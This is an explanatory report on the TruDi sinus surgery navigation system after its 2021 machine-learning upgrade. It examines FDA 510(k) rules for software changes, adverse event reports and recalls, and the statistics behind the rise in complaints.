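Federal regulations require a new 510(k) when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or when it makes a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer makes the first decision. In October 2017 the FDA published guidance called *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*, which turns the rule into a series of questions. In simplified form, they are:

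1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, or only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, the maker generally needs no new 510(k).
2. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control? If so, the maker should submit one.
3. Does it require a new or modified safeguard against significant harm? If so, the maker should submit one.
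4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance closely tied to the intended use? If so, the maker should submit one.

If none of the answers calls for a submission, the manufacturer records its reasoning and keeps it on file. The industry calls this record a letter to file, although the manufacturer doesn't send it to the FDA. Inspectors can ask to see it later. If they disagree with the reasoning, the agency can demand a 510(k) and treat the changed device as illegally marketed in the meantime. The manufacturer also has to compare its device with the last cleared version, so that it cannot avoid a submission by splitting a large change into small ones.

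Acclarent could have argued that it only needed to document the upgrade in its own files, without a new FDA submission. TruDi's intended use was still to help surgeons navigate instruments to a target. According to the manufacturer, tracking and registration did not rely on the labels. The surgeon could still see the original scan and decided where to move the instrument.

The case for a new submission looks stronger. Warning a surgeon that an instrument is near the brain is a clinical function closely tied to navigation. A label that is too small can delay the warning, and a surgeon used to warnings may assume the instrument is at a safe distance when none appears. Version 2 had no such label, so it had no safeguard against an incorrect label.

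The FDA also regarded the automatic labelling of scans as something it might need to review. Before TruSeg launched, the agency had already cleared automatic labelling software as a medical device, including Varian's AI Segmentation, a radiotherapy planning product, in April 2021. That product had a different use and was sold separately, so its clearance does not prove that Acclarent needed clearance for a feature inside an existing device.

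None of this shows that Acclarent broke the rules. The company's file could contain a careful risk analysis with tests on hundreds of scans, or the FDA could have given advice privately. Reading the file would settle most of these questions, and a court or the FDA could obtain it.

### Why TruDi is missing from the FDA's AI list

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. In late February 2026, the list covered decisions up to 29 September 2025 and had no entry for TruDi or any other Acclarent product. The list has grown since then, and TruDi may have been added. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026.

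The FDA builds the February list mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is incomplete. The summary for version 3 of TruDi contains no such term, so the search would not have found it. TruDi's absence from the list therefore does not show that it contains no machine learning, or that the FDA looked at the feature and decided that it did not count. In effect, a company can keep a product off the list, intentionally or not, by leaving these terms out of its summary. The FDA now encourages companies to include the information.

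Inclusion on the AI list may depend heavily on wording, as two entries show. Brainlab's ENT EM, a competing navigation system with the same product code as TruDi, is listed with a clearance date of April 2023. Version 8 of the CARTO 3 heart-mapping software from Biosense Webster, the company that manufactured TruDi, is also listed. The FDA cleared that software on 7 September 2023, less than seven weeks after TruDi version 3. TruDi was not on the list, although Acclarent had advertised it for two years as using machine learning.

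TruDi's absence from the list affects research as well as buyers. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the list. At least 115 of those reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The total therefore excludes reports about TruDi. Lenz advises readers to check other sources when they cannot find a product, and says clinicians have complained that performance data for AI software is hard to find.

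### Is the 510(k) route suited to AI?

Alexander Everhart, an instructor at Washington University's medical school who specializes in device regulation, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI-enabled devices are safe and effective. Everhart argues that manufacturers can satisfy the rules by citing older devices that had no AI. Manufacturers have long presented new devices as updates of old ones, but AI adds uncertainty to this practice. In Everhart's view, the public is relying on manufacturers to do a good job.

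TruDi fits this description in that the FDA cleared every predicate behind version 3 before Acclarent announced any machine learning. Comparing version 3 with those devices can show that it still tracks an instrument as well as before, but not how good its labels are, because the older devices had no labels.

There is some evidence of a wider problem. In a *JAMA Health Forum* research letter cited by Reuters, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorization, about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that testing missed some faults. They could also mean that software manufacturers find and correct faults faster, and the comparison alone cannot show which explanation is right.

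Under the 510(k) route, FDA reviewers can demand evidence of a new feature's performance when it differs from the predicate device, including tests on scans from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The agency states that devices on its AI list have passed a focused review of safety and effectiveness, including whether the manufacturer's studies suited the intended use.

But FDA reviewers can ask these questions only if the manufacturer files a submission. If Acclarent launched TruSeg with a letter to file, the weak point was the rule that lets manufacturers decide whether their own changes need a new submission. In that case, a stricter standard of equivalence would have made no difference in 2021, because the FDA would have had no submission to review.

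### The dispute over FDA staff

Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing key staff. Around 2022 the FDA had recruited more AI specialists, many for its Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability. These specialists tried to "break" the models in submissions by testing them in many clinical situations, and checked whether performance deteriorated over time. They also explained the technology to senior regulators, some of whom did not understand it, according to one former employee.

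The division had about 40 people in early 2025, before about 15 were laid off or chose to leave during the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its staff of roughly 30. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled, and one former reviewer warned that "things are more likely to be missed".

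Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. He said patient safety is the FDA's highest priority and that it continues to recruit people with AI expertise. His reply, as Reuters reports it, includes no staffing figures. The former employees' accounts are specific but anonymous, and neither side has offered a measure of whether reviews have become worse.

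Whichever side is right, the cuts cannot explain how TruDi reached the market, because they came more than three years after the upgrade and about a year and a half after the FDA cleared version 3. They matter more for future products of this kind.

### Which rules would apply today

A manufacturer adding automatic labels to a navigation system in 2026 would still begin by deciding for itself whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But the guidance on what to submit has changed, and the manufacturer could now seek clearance for later changes in advance.

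Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. In its submission, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new 510(k). The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

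A plan of this kind would suit retraining TruSeg on more scans, with a minimum accuracy for each structure set beforehand. It would be less suitable for introducing TruSeg, because the FDA would have to review the feature before it could judge a plan for changing it. According to the listing *K231862*, version 3 has no authorized plan, so its manufacturer could not use one to add or retrain a feature under that clearance.

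In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance on what submissions for AI-enabled software should contain. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, where the training and test data came from, how accurate the model is for different groups of patients, and how they will monitor it after launch. It includes an example of a public summary with a model card, which briefly describes what a model does, how the manufacturer tested it and where it may fail. A summary like that would give surgeons much of the information that Acclarent has not published about TruSeg. But guidance is not binding, and it has no effect on a change that a manufacturer never submits.

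Two developments from 2026 are less important here. A new quality regulation took effect in February and brought FDA rules closer to the international standard for device makers. It still requires manufacturers to review, test and document design changes, but it does not require them to send every change to the FDA. The agency also finalized guidance on clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. FDA's *CDRH New* lists a public meeting about the guidance on 11 March. The law exempts some of this software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images, such as TruSeg.

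## What do the malfunction and injury reports say?

The FDA relies partly on reports from others to learn about problems with devices already on the market. Reports about TruDi usually allege that it gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. The published accounts are brief and don't establish whether machine learning contributed to the alleged errors.

### What counts as a medical device report

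A medical device report describes an incident in which a device may have caused or contributed to a death or injury. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a study of surgical robots that used the same FDA data, explains that a report can also describe a malfunction that hurt nobody, if a recurrence could lead to death or injury. So if a surgeon notices that TruDi's icon is in the wrong place and stops in time, the malfunction may still be reported.

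Each report gives the type of event, such as a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. Under federal rules, a serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The type reflects what the reporter believes, so if a patient dies but the reporter doesn't think the device could have been a factor, the report should not be classified as a death, even if its text mentions one. Reuters mentions no deaths among the TruDi reports.

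Companies and hospitals have different duties to report:

| Who | Must tell the FDA about | Must tell the manufacturer about |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | – |

Doctors, patients and consumers may also submit reports, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* search page, where the public can look up these reports.

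A hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction to anyone if nobody was injured. The FDA usually learns of one only if somebody in the operating room tells the company, which then has to report it. So the database often contains the company's retelling of what a surgeon or sales representative said.

### What an entry in MAUDE contains

The FDA's *MDR Data Files* page offers the MAUDE reports for download and lists a master file of about 23.6 million records through 2025. MAUDE's online search covers the last ten years, which includes TruDi's whole time on the market.

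The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains what each field in an entry means. These are the most useful ones for judging a report about TruDi:

| Field | What it can tell a reader |
|---|---|
| Date of event | Whether the operation took place before or after the upgrade |
| Device problem code | The standard category that the reporter thought fitted best |
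| Event description | What the reporter says happened |
| Manufacturer narrative | What the company adds, including any findings of its own |
| Device evaluated by manufacturer | Whether the company examined the device or a related one |
| Remedial action | Whether the company started a recall or took another step |
| 510(k) number | Which FDA clearance covers the device |

The reports have no field for the software version or for whether a machine-learning feature was switched on. The public can learn these details only if someone includes them in one of the narratives.

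The date of the event is a better guide than the 510(k) number to whether a report involves the upgraded software. Acclarent sold at least some of its later software under the January 2020 clearance, so reports from before and after the upgrade could carry the same number. The date can also mislead, because a hospital may still have been running older software after the upgrade.

### The FDA's warnings about these reports

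Many entries contain little detail. MAUDE does not display fields that the person filing the report left empty, and the FDA removes some text before publication. It replaces trade secrets and confidential business information with "(b)(4)", and personal or medical details with "(b)(6)". A company's explanation of how its labelling algorithm failed could well be redacted under (b)(4), which would hide the detail that matters most for TruDi.

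The number of reports can be higher or lower than the number of events. A patient, an importer and a manufacturer may each report the same operation. TruDi's manufacturer and distributor were separate companies, which may have made duplicate reports more likely. But the FDA also lets some companies file one report that summarizes many events. Follow-up reports are less likely to inflate the count, because they keep the original report's number and MAUDE adds their contents to the same entry.

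The FDA says the reports alone cannot establish how common a problem is or what caused it, because people fail to report events, the reports contain inaccuracies, often nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the database doesn't record how often anyone uses the device. The agency adds that the data is not meant to "evaluate a change in event rates over time", though readers may be tempted to use the TruDi figures that way.

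Under federal rules, a company may also file a report and still deny that its product contributed to the event. This protects companies that report before they know what happened, and it means that a report from TruDi's own manufacturer would not be an admission of fault.

### What Reuters counted

The TruDi figures come from the article that Reuters published on 9 February 2026. It describes all the reports as unconfirmed.

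| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction reports | 7 | No separate figure |
| Injury reports | 1 | No separate figure |
| All reports | 8 | At least 100 |
| People injured, according to the reports | No separate figure | At least 10, between late 2021 and November 2025 |

One of the last two rows counts reports and the other counts people. The reports that describe the ten injuries are probably among the 100, so adding the two figures would be a mistake. Reuters does not say how many operations the 100 reports cover. The number is below 100 if some operations produced more than one report.

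It is also unclear how Reuters divided the reports. The article refers to reports the FDA "had received" before the upgrade and those it has received since, which suggests that Reuters sorted them by date of receipt. If so, an operation in the summer of 2021 reported that winter would count as "after", although the surgeon could not have used the new features.

Before the upgrade, one of the eight reports described an injury. Afterwards, the proportion was about one in ten, if each injured person corresponds to one report. The number of reports rose steeply, but there is no sign that a larger share of them involved injuries. This is weak evidence because the earlier period had only one injury.

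### The injuries

Reuters describes four of the injuries. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. Such a leak requires a hole in the skull base and the membrane that lines it, and bacteria can reach the brain through the same hole. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull by mistake. The other two patients allegedly suffered strokes after accidental damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas.

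A navigation error of a millimetre or two could plausibly contribute to any of these injuries, but surgeons also cause injuries like these when the navigation is accurate or not in use.

The article does not describe the other injuries, of which there were at least six, or their severity. It paraphrases the TruDi reports without quoting them or giving report numbers, and it does not give the manufacturer's conclusion in any individual case. Readers therefore cannot tell from the article whether a surgeon had checked the icon against a landmark, or whether any of the reports mentions TruSeg or TruPath.

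After reporting that ten people were injured, Reuters writes that "most" allegedly involved TruDi giving surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. It is unclear whether "most" refers to the ten injuries or to all the reports.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that people have attributed to AI, lists the two stroke cases as *Incident 1436* (2026) and *Incident 1528* (2026). The entries add little independent evidence, because the first cites only the Reuters article and the second adds only an article by the website Futurism that relies on Reuters. Both entries name TruPath among the systems allegedly involved, although TruPath probably finds its routes with a conventional search.

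### How an investigation could test the allegation

The manufacturer could check whether the icon was really in the wrong place for at least some operations, because TruDi can store a log of the instrument's position. The Houston researchers replayed logs like these to measure TruDi's accuracy.

An investigator could do the same after an injury. A new CT scan would show where the hole in the bone was. The investigator would line this scan up with the one from before the operation, then look up where TruDi had shown the tip at the time of the injury.

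If the logged tip position was in open air, 4 mm from the hole, the likely cause would be a tracking or registration error. If it was at the hole, the icon was correct, and the investigator would consider the surgeon's decisions or a missing warning. The investigator could check separately for wrong labels by running the same software on the original scan and comparing its labels with an expert's.

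This method wouldn't work if the hospital hadn't saved the log, or if the surgeon had caused the injury with an instrument that TruDi wasn't tracking. But it could distinguish between most of the competing explanations, and a few sentences about the result in the manufacturer's narrative would be more useful than many reports without that detail.

### Complaints about other navigation systems

Inaccurate navigation was a known problem before TruDi went on sale. In June 2017 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017) passed on an FDA safety communication about surgical navigation systems. The FDA recommended repeated landmark checks and told surgeons not to rely on a system that still seemed inaccurate after troubleshooting.

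The best survey of such complaints is *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022), which searched MAUDE for reports about sinus navigation systems from 2018 to 2022. It found 1,565 reports describing 1,857 events, and sorted them into problems with the device and harm to the patient:

| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| System did not function | 512 |
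| Imprecise navigation | 427 |
| Problems sensing the instrument | 277 |
| Other device problems | 618 |
| Cerebrospinal fluid leak | 14 |
| Injury inside the skull | 4 |
| Bleeding | 3 |
| Other harm to patients | 2 |

So imprecision was the second most common complaint about sinus navigation in general. TruDi had only eight reports before the upgrade, far fewer than this total, even allowing for the study running some months longer. Perhaps few surgeons were using TruDi, or its users seldom reported problems.

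In the study, imprecise navigation was also associated with injury. The odds of a cerebrospinal fluid leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecise navigation as with other device problems (95% confidence interval 3.66 to 74). The interval is very wide because there were so few leaks. Imprecision could cause leaks directly. A surgeon knows to stop using a screen that goes dark, but a misplaced icon can lead an instrument through the skull base without any sign of trouble. Reporting habits could also explain some of the association, because a surgeon who has just caused a leak has a strong reason to ask whether the navigation was off.

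Harm to patients made up 1.2% of the events in this study and roughly a tenth of the TruDi reports after the upgrade. The gap may come from differences in counting or reporting, because the study counted events while Reuters counted people and reports, and TruDi's share would also be high if its users rarely reported harmless faults. The FDA warns against comparing devices in this way. One of the eight reports from before the upgrade described an injury, so the high share may have nothing to do with machine learning.

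### What the manufacturer found in its own instruments

TruDi's owners have acknowledged some accuracy problems in recall notices. The FDA's *TPLC* page for this type of device lists five recalls posted between December 2021 and November 2025, four by Acclarent or Integra and one by Stryker, a competitor. Acclarent's 2023 recall concerned a difference between the displayed and actual positions of a curette's tip.

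Acclarent had begun another recall on 12 November 2021, six weeks after it announced the upgrade. According to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), it covered 1,543 TruDi suction instruments that had the wrong calibration. The calibration is a stored value for the position of an instrument's tip relative to the sensor inside it. If that value is wrong, the instrument's icon appears in the wrong place, even if the surgeon has registered the patient well.

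According to the notice, the error could lead to injuries including a cerebrospinal fluid leak and damage to the carotid artery or the optic nerve if the surgeon didn't notice it. Reuters found two of these three types of injury in the reports, and a calibration error can cause them without any machine learning.

In July 2024 Integra, the next owner, recalled 265 straight suction instruments, again because of incorrect calibration, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024). The adapter recall of October 2025 also concerned accuracy.

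The Reuters article does not mention these recalls, so it is unclear whether any of the injured patients' surgeons were using a recalled instrument. The recalls show that TruDi sometimes reached hospitals with parts that could make it display an instrument in the wrong place. A report alleging a misplaced icon is therefore plausible, but the most obvious explanation may be a badly calibrated suction tube.

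### Integra's reply

Johnson & Johnson referred questions about the reports to Integra, which now owns TruDi. Integra told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that involved an adverse event. It also said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the alleged injuries and either TruDi or its AI technology.

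The reports are weak evidence that TruDi malfunctioned or contributed to harm. Integra is right that a report cannot prove cause, and the FDA agrees, but Integra's "nothing more" goes too far. If the system had worked normally and the operation had gone wrong for some other reason, no report would be needed. These reports exist because somebody thought TruDi might have malfunctioned or contributed to harm, and many of them allege a specific fault.

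The second part of the reply is harder to judge from outside. The manufacturer is best placed to have examined the devices and their logs, so Integra may have good grounds for its confidence. But it also has an interest in the answer, since Acclarent is a defendant in both lawsuits. In its reply, as Reuters reports it, Integra does not say how many of the cases it investigated or what it found.

### The other devices Reuters named

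In a wider count, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on products in the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable or a flat battery, so the total is a poor measure of AI problems. The count of 115 is also a loose measure, because a report can mention software without blaming the AI, and the person filing a report may not realize that an algorithm was at fault.

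The list covered 1,357 products, so the average was about one report per product over almost five years. TruDi, which was not on the list, had at least 100 reports over a similar period. But many of the listed products only analyse images, and a fault in such software is less likely to cause immediate injury than a fault in a system that guides instruments near the brain.

One of the roughly 115 software complaints was a June 2025 report about Sonio Detect, which helps analyse prenatal ultrasound images. The report alleged that the software's "ai algorithm is faulty" and that it mislabelled parts of the fetus, but did not mention harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

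At least 16 other reports were about Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors allegedly missing abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed an abnormal rhythm or pause in only one case. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, and had told the FDA that user confusion caused some incidents.

Both cases help in interpreting the TruDi reports. The Sonio report shows that a user can identify a labelling fault and name the algorithm, at least when the wrong label is visible on the screen. Medtronic's answer shows how far a manufacturer's conclusions can differ from the original complaints. Medtronic gave a count but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each incident, so outsiders cannot verify the count. Integra has given Reuters no comparable breakdown for TruDi.

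### What has happened since

Neither the FDA nor Congress appears to have responded publicly to the TruDi reports specifically. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told Reuters that the agency does not discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters, so it could be investigating without having said so.

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched AEMS, a single system for adverse event reports, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in product regulation. The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with AEMS in May. A single system may make reports easier to find, but it cannot fill in details missing from the reports.

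In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces new content such as text, and invited comments until 19 October. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm, explains that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper is not a reply to the TruDi case, and TruSeg labels scans rather than generating content. But if monitoring consisted mostly of reports like the TruDi ones, the FDA could again have a hundred complaints and no way to tell what caused them.

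The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a general briefing for members of Congress, puts the number of authorized AI devices at about 1,450.

TruDi remains on sale. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Integra LifeSciences said its ear, nose and throat sales had grown 2.2%, partly because of the single-use instruments that work with TruDi, despite a fall in sales of sinuplasty balloons.

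## What fault led to the 2023 recall?

A change to TruDi's software made the system show the tip of one instrument, the TruDi Curette, in the wrong place. Acclarent has not published how the error arose or how large it was. Machine learning is an unlikely cause, because the fault affected the displayed position of a single instrument.

### What Acclarent told hospitals

On 21 September 2023 Acclarent wrote to customers asking them to stop using the curette, a scraping tool, with version 2.3.1 of TruDi's software until they had installed version 2.3.2. According to the FDA's record of the recall, the real location of the curette's tip differed from the one shown on the screen. The record lists longer surgery, a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, visual impairment and damage to the skull base as possible results. It does not mention any patient who was harmed.

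The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change", although it can revise that finding until it closes the recall. Acclarent told customers not to send their curettes back, since the FDA uses the word "recall" for corrections as well as removals. If new software was enough to fix the problem, the curettes themselves were probably not defective.

A later version of the software probably introduced the error. Innolitics' *K201174* (2020) reports that when the FDA cleared the curette in August 2020, the curette was compatible with software version 2.0 and later, and its tracking met the 2 mm specification in bench tests.

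The recall covered 141 units in 29 states and Washington, DC. The units were probably navigation systems rather than curettes, because the record gives the system's product identifier and Acclarent's leaflet lists the curette in packs of five. The FDA put the recall in Class II, its middle category, for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm or that are unlikely to cause serious harm.

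As of 1 September 2026, almost three years later, the FDA still listed the recall as open. It uses this status when the manufacturer has not yet corrected or removed every product. Some hospitals may still have the old software, or Acclarent may lack confirmation that they replaced it.

### How software finds the tip

The curette's sensor sits about 1 cm behind the tip. To show the tip, the software needs the calibration value, or offset: the distance and direction from the sensor to the tip. Pinsky, Zoabi and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration of a rigid ENT tool*, a patent owned by Biosense Webster, call this a "conversion relation". In its simplest form, the calculation is:

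tip = s + Q·d

Here s is the sensor's tracked position, Q is a rotation that describes which way the sensor points, and d is the stored offset. Suppose the sensor is 60 mm inside the nose and the offset is 10 mm. If the curette points straight in, its tip is 70 mm deep. If the surgeon could turn it sideways without moving the sensor, the tip would be 60 mm deep and 10 mm to one side.

Small manufacturing differences can give two instruments of the same model different offsets. *Catheter calibration and usage monitoring system*, on Google Patents, describes one solution for tracked catheters. The manufacturer holds each catheter in a known position in a known magnetic field, calculates its offset from the sensor's signals, and stores the result on a chip in the catheter. The navigation computer reads the chip before the procedure.

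Pinsky and colleagues describe another method, for rigid tools with a sensor near the handle. The user touches the tool's tip to a calibration device that contains a second sensor, and the software calculates the offset from the positions of the two sensors.

TruDi's suction instruments also contain a memory chip, which Acclarent checked during testing, according to the device summary on Innolitics. There is no public information on whether the curette stores its offset the same way.

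### What a wrong offset would do

The FDA's record does not explain why version 2.3.1 misplaced the curette's tip. A wrong offset is one possible explanation, because it could affect only one type of instrument. The examples below illustrate how such a fault would work and do not describe what happened.

The curette has the same sensor assembly as the TruDi Probe, but the probe's sensor is at its tip. If a software update applied the probe's offset to the curette, and that offset was zero, the system would show the curette's tip at the sensor's position. With the sensor 60 mm deep and the curette pointing straight in, the system would show the tip at 60 mm when it was at 70 mm. The surgeon would see 10 mm of free space in front of a wall that the curette was already touching, even though the system tracked the sensor perfectly.

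Many surgeons would notice an error that large. If the software stored the offset as 7 mm instead of 10 mm, the icon would be only 3 mm behind the tip, which is harder to notice but still enough to matter at the skull base.

The stored direction can also be wrong. If the sensor is a distance L from the tip and the direction is off by an angle θ, the icon moves by 2L·sin(θ/2). For the curette, an error of 5 degrees would move it by 0.9 mm. The competing Karl Storz curette that Acclarent used as its predicate has its sensor about 6 cm from the tip, so the same error would move its icon by 5.2 mm. Placing the sensor close to the tip therefore limits the effect of a direction error, but it does not protect against a software mistake.

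Registering the patient again would not fix a wrong offset. The error stays the same size but changes direction whenever the surgeon turns the instrument, so no single shift of the scan can cancel it. Staff register the patient with a separate probe, so the registration could look excellent even if the instrument's offset was wrong.

TruDi's interference warnings would not catch a wrong offset either, because it does not disturb the magnetic field. Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2020), written for software version 2.1.1, explains that the green crosshairs turn yellow when there is slight metal interference, and that the system hides the instrument if the metal is inside the tracked area.

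The usual landmark check would reveal the error only if the surgeon used the curette rather than the probe. According to the manual, TruDi can display only one instrument at a time, so the surgeon could not compare the two on the screen. Under the manual's instructions, the surgeon should continue with the endoscope alone if accuracy seems poor and removing metal does not help.

The same limitation applies to accuracy studies. In 2022, Allen and colleagues found good accuracy with version 2.3, but a study can detect a fault in the curette's position only if its surgeons use the curette.

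### Was machine learning involved?

Machine learning probably did not cause the fault. A wrong TruSeg label should not move any icon, and its effects would not be limited to the curette. The FDA's record does not mention machine learning, labels or routes.

The fault could be indirectly linked to the 2021 upgrade through shared code, since version 2.3.1 almost certainly came after the upgrade. But routine changes can also cause such faults, and Acclarent has not published a list of the changes between versions.

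The recall shows that a software change caused a position error in TruDi. An icon can therefore be misplaced without poor registration or a surgeon's mistake, so when a report alleges misplacement, investigators have reason to check the software version as well as the surgeon's technique.

The recall has come up in the Texas litigation, but its connection to those two operations is doubtful because both used balloons and the recall concerns only the curette. Both operations took place before Acclarent sent its notice, but the dates alone do not rule out a connection, because hospitals may have been running version 2.3.1 before anyone found the fault.

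### TruDi's other recalls

There are four other known recalls of TruDi products, and all of them concern how accurately the system shows an instrument:

| Start of recall | Product | Units | Stated fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Suction instruments | 14 | Calibration made the tip's orientation wrong on the screen |
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Incorrect calibration |
| September 2023 | Navigation system with the curette | 141 | Software put the tip in the wrong place |
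| July 2024 | Straight suction instruments | 265 | Incorrect calibration |
| October 2025 | Instrument adapters | 1,198 | Some combinations with the patient tracker may miss the accuracy specification |

Only the 2023 recall has software as its stated cause. RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020) describes the first recall, which began two and a half years before the machine-learning upgrade and is the only one RegDataLab lists as closed. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025) lists the adapter recall as ongoing.

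The lot numbers suggest that the calibration problem lasted for years. They appear to contain manufacturing dates. If so, the suction instruments in the RegDataLab notice for November 2021 were made between 12 March 2019 and 7 July 2021. The earliest would have been made six days after the first recall began, and all of them before Acclarent announced the upgrade. The lots in the 2024 recall appear to date from August to October 2023.

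These suction instruments are reusable and last for 30 rounds of cleaning and sterilization, so surgeons could use one badly calibrated tube in about 30 operations. The curette is single-use, but a fault in the workstation's software would affect every new curette until someone installed the correction.

### How common are recalls of AI devices?

The best-known study is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a letter by Lee, Kramer and colleagues that appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 and was cited by Reuters. They matched 950 devices from the FDA's AI list to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). A recall that covered two devices counted twice.

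They grouped the recalls by the cause that the manufacturer gave:

| Cause | Recalls | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

The researchers did not separate AI faults from other faults in the same products. A physical hazard is unlikely to come from an algorithm, and a measurement error may come from a bad sensor or ordinary code. The letter therefore measures how often manufacturers recall products that contain AI, rather than how often the AI fails.

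The letter's best-known finding is that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The researchers compared this with the rate for all 510(k) devices, which they took from earlier research on clearances from 2008 to 2017. The comparison has a serious weakness, because many AI devices were so new that there had been little time for late recalls.

If every device has one recall in each year after clearance, researchers who follow a device for ten years will find 10% of its recalls in the first year, and researchers who follow it for only two years will find 50%. Differences in follow-up time could therefore explain some of the apparent difference between AI devices and others, but the letter does not show how much.

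The 43% is also a share of recalls, not of devices. The letter estimates that 96.6% of the 950 devices went a full year without a recall, so only about 32 had one in that time. A few products with several recalls each could account for much of the recalls total.

Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

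TruDi had both features in 2023. Its clearance summaries contain no patient data, and its owner at the time, Johnson & Johnson, is publicly traded. But neither association proves causation. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may lead public companies to launch products too quickly. Large companies may also sell more units and hear about more faults.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. In the published reply, the department did not identify an error in them.

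TruDi was almost certainly not among the 950 devices, because it was still missing from the FDA's AI list in early 2026. If the researchers had included it, the curette recall would probably have counted as a measurement error. It would not have counted as an early recall, because it began more than three and a half years after the January 2020 clearance that covered the software. The researchers measured time from clearance, so they can miss a fault that appears soon after a software update. They also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so their figures would not include a similar error that a company quietly corrected in its next version.

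## Does the rise in reports show that the upgrade caused harm?

The rise in reports does not show that the upgrade caused harm. Reports about TruDi arrived about ten times as often after the 2021 upgrade, too large an increase to be due to chance. But the number of reports depends on how often surgeons used TruDi and how readily people reported problems, as well as on how safe it was. Nobody has published the number of operations in which surgeons used the system, but average use probably grew about threefold. That would make the rise in injuries unsurprising, but would not explain the rise in all reports.

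### From counts to rates

The periods before and after the upgrade differ in length, so the counts need converting to rates. The first commercial operations took place on 16 April 2018, according to MPO, about 41 months before Acclarent announced the upgrade. The Reuters count includes injuries up to November 2025, about 50 months after the announcement.

- Before: 8 reports ÷ 41 months × 12 = 2.3 a year
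- After: 100 reports ÷ 50 months × 12 = 24 a year

The later rate is 10.25 times the earlier one. Reuters does not give an end date for its count of at least 100 reports. If the count ran until the article appeared in February 2026, the later rate would be about 23 a year.

The start of the later period is also uncertain, but the rise appears with any reasonable choice of dates. MPO (2022) carried the launch announcement on 19 January 2022, almost four months after Acclarent first issued it, and hospitals may have taken longer still to install the software. If the later period began on 19 January and all 100 reports came after that date, the ratio would be 12. If four of them came before it, the ratio would be about 8.

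### Why the number of operations matters

The number of reports is the product of four things:

Reports = N × r × q × m

The number of reports is the number of operations multiplied by the proportion that have a reportable problem, the proportion of those problems that somebody reports, and the average number of reports for each reported problem. Only the proportion of operations with a problem measures how safe the system is. If monthly use tripled, people became 50% more likely to report a problem, and duplicates added 20% to the count, reports would rise 5.4-fold with no change in safety. The problem rate would then have to rise 1.9-fold to account for the full increase of about tenfold. If use grew fivefold and reporting doubled, those two changes would account for almost all of the increase.

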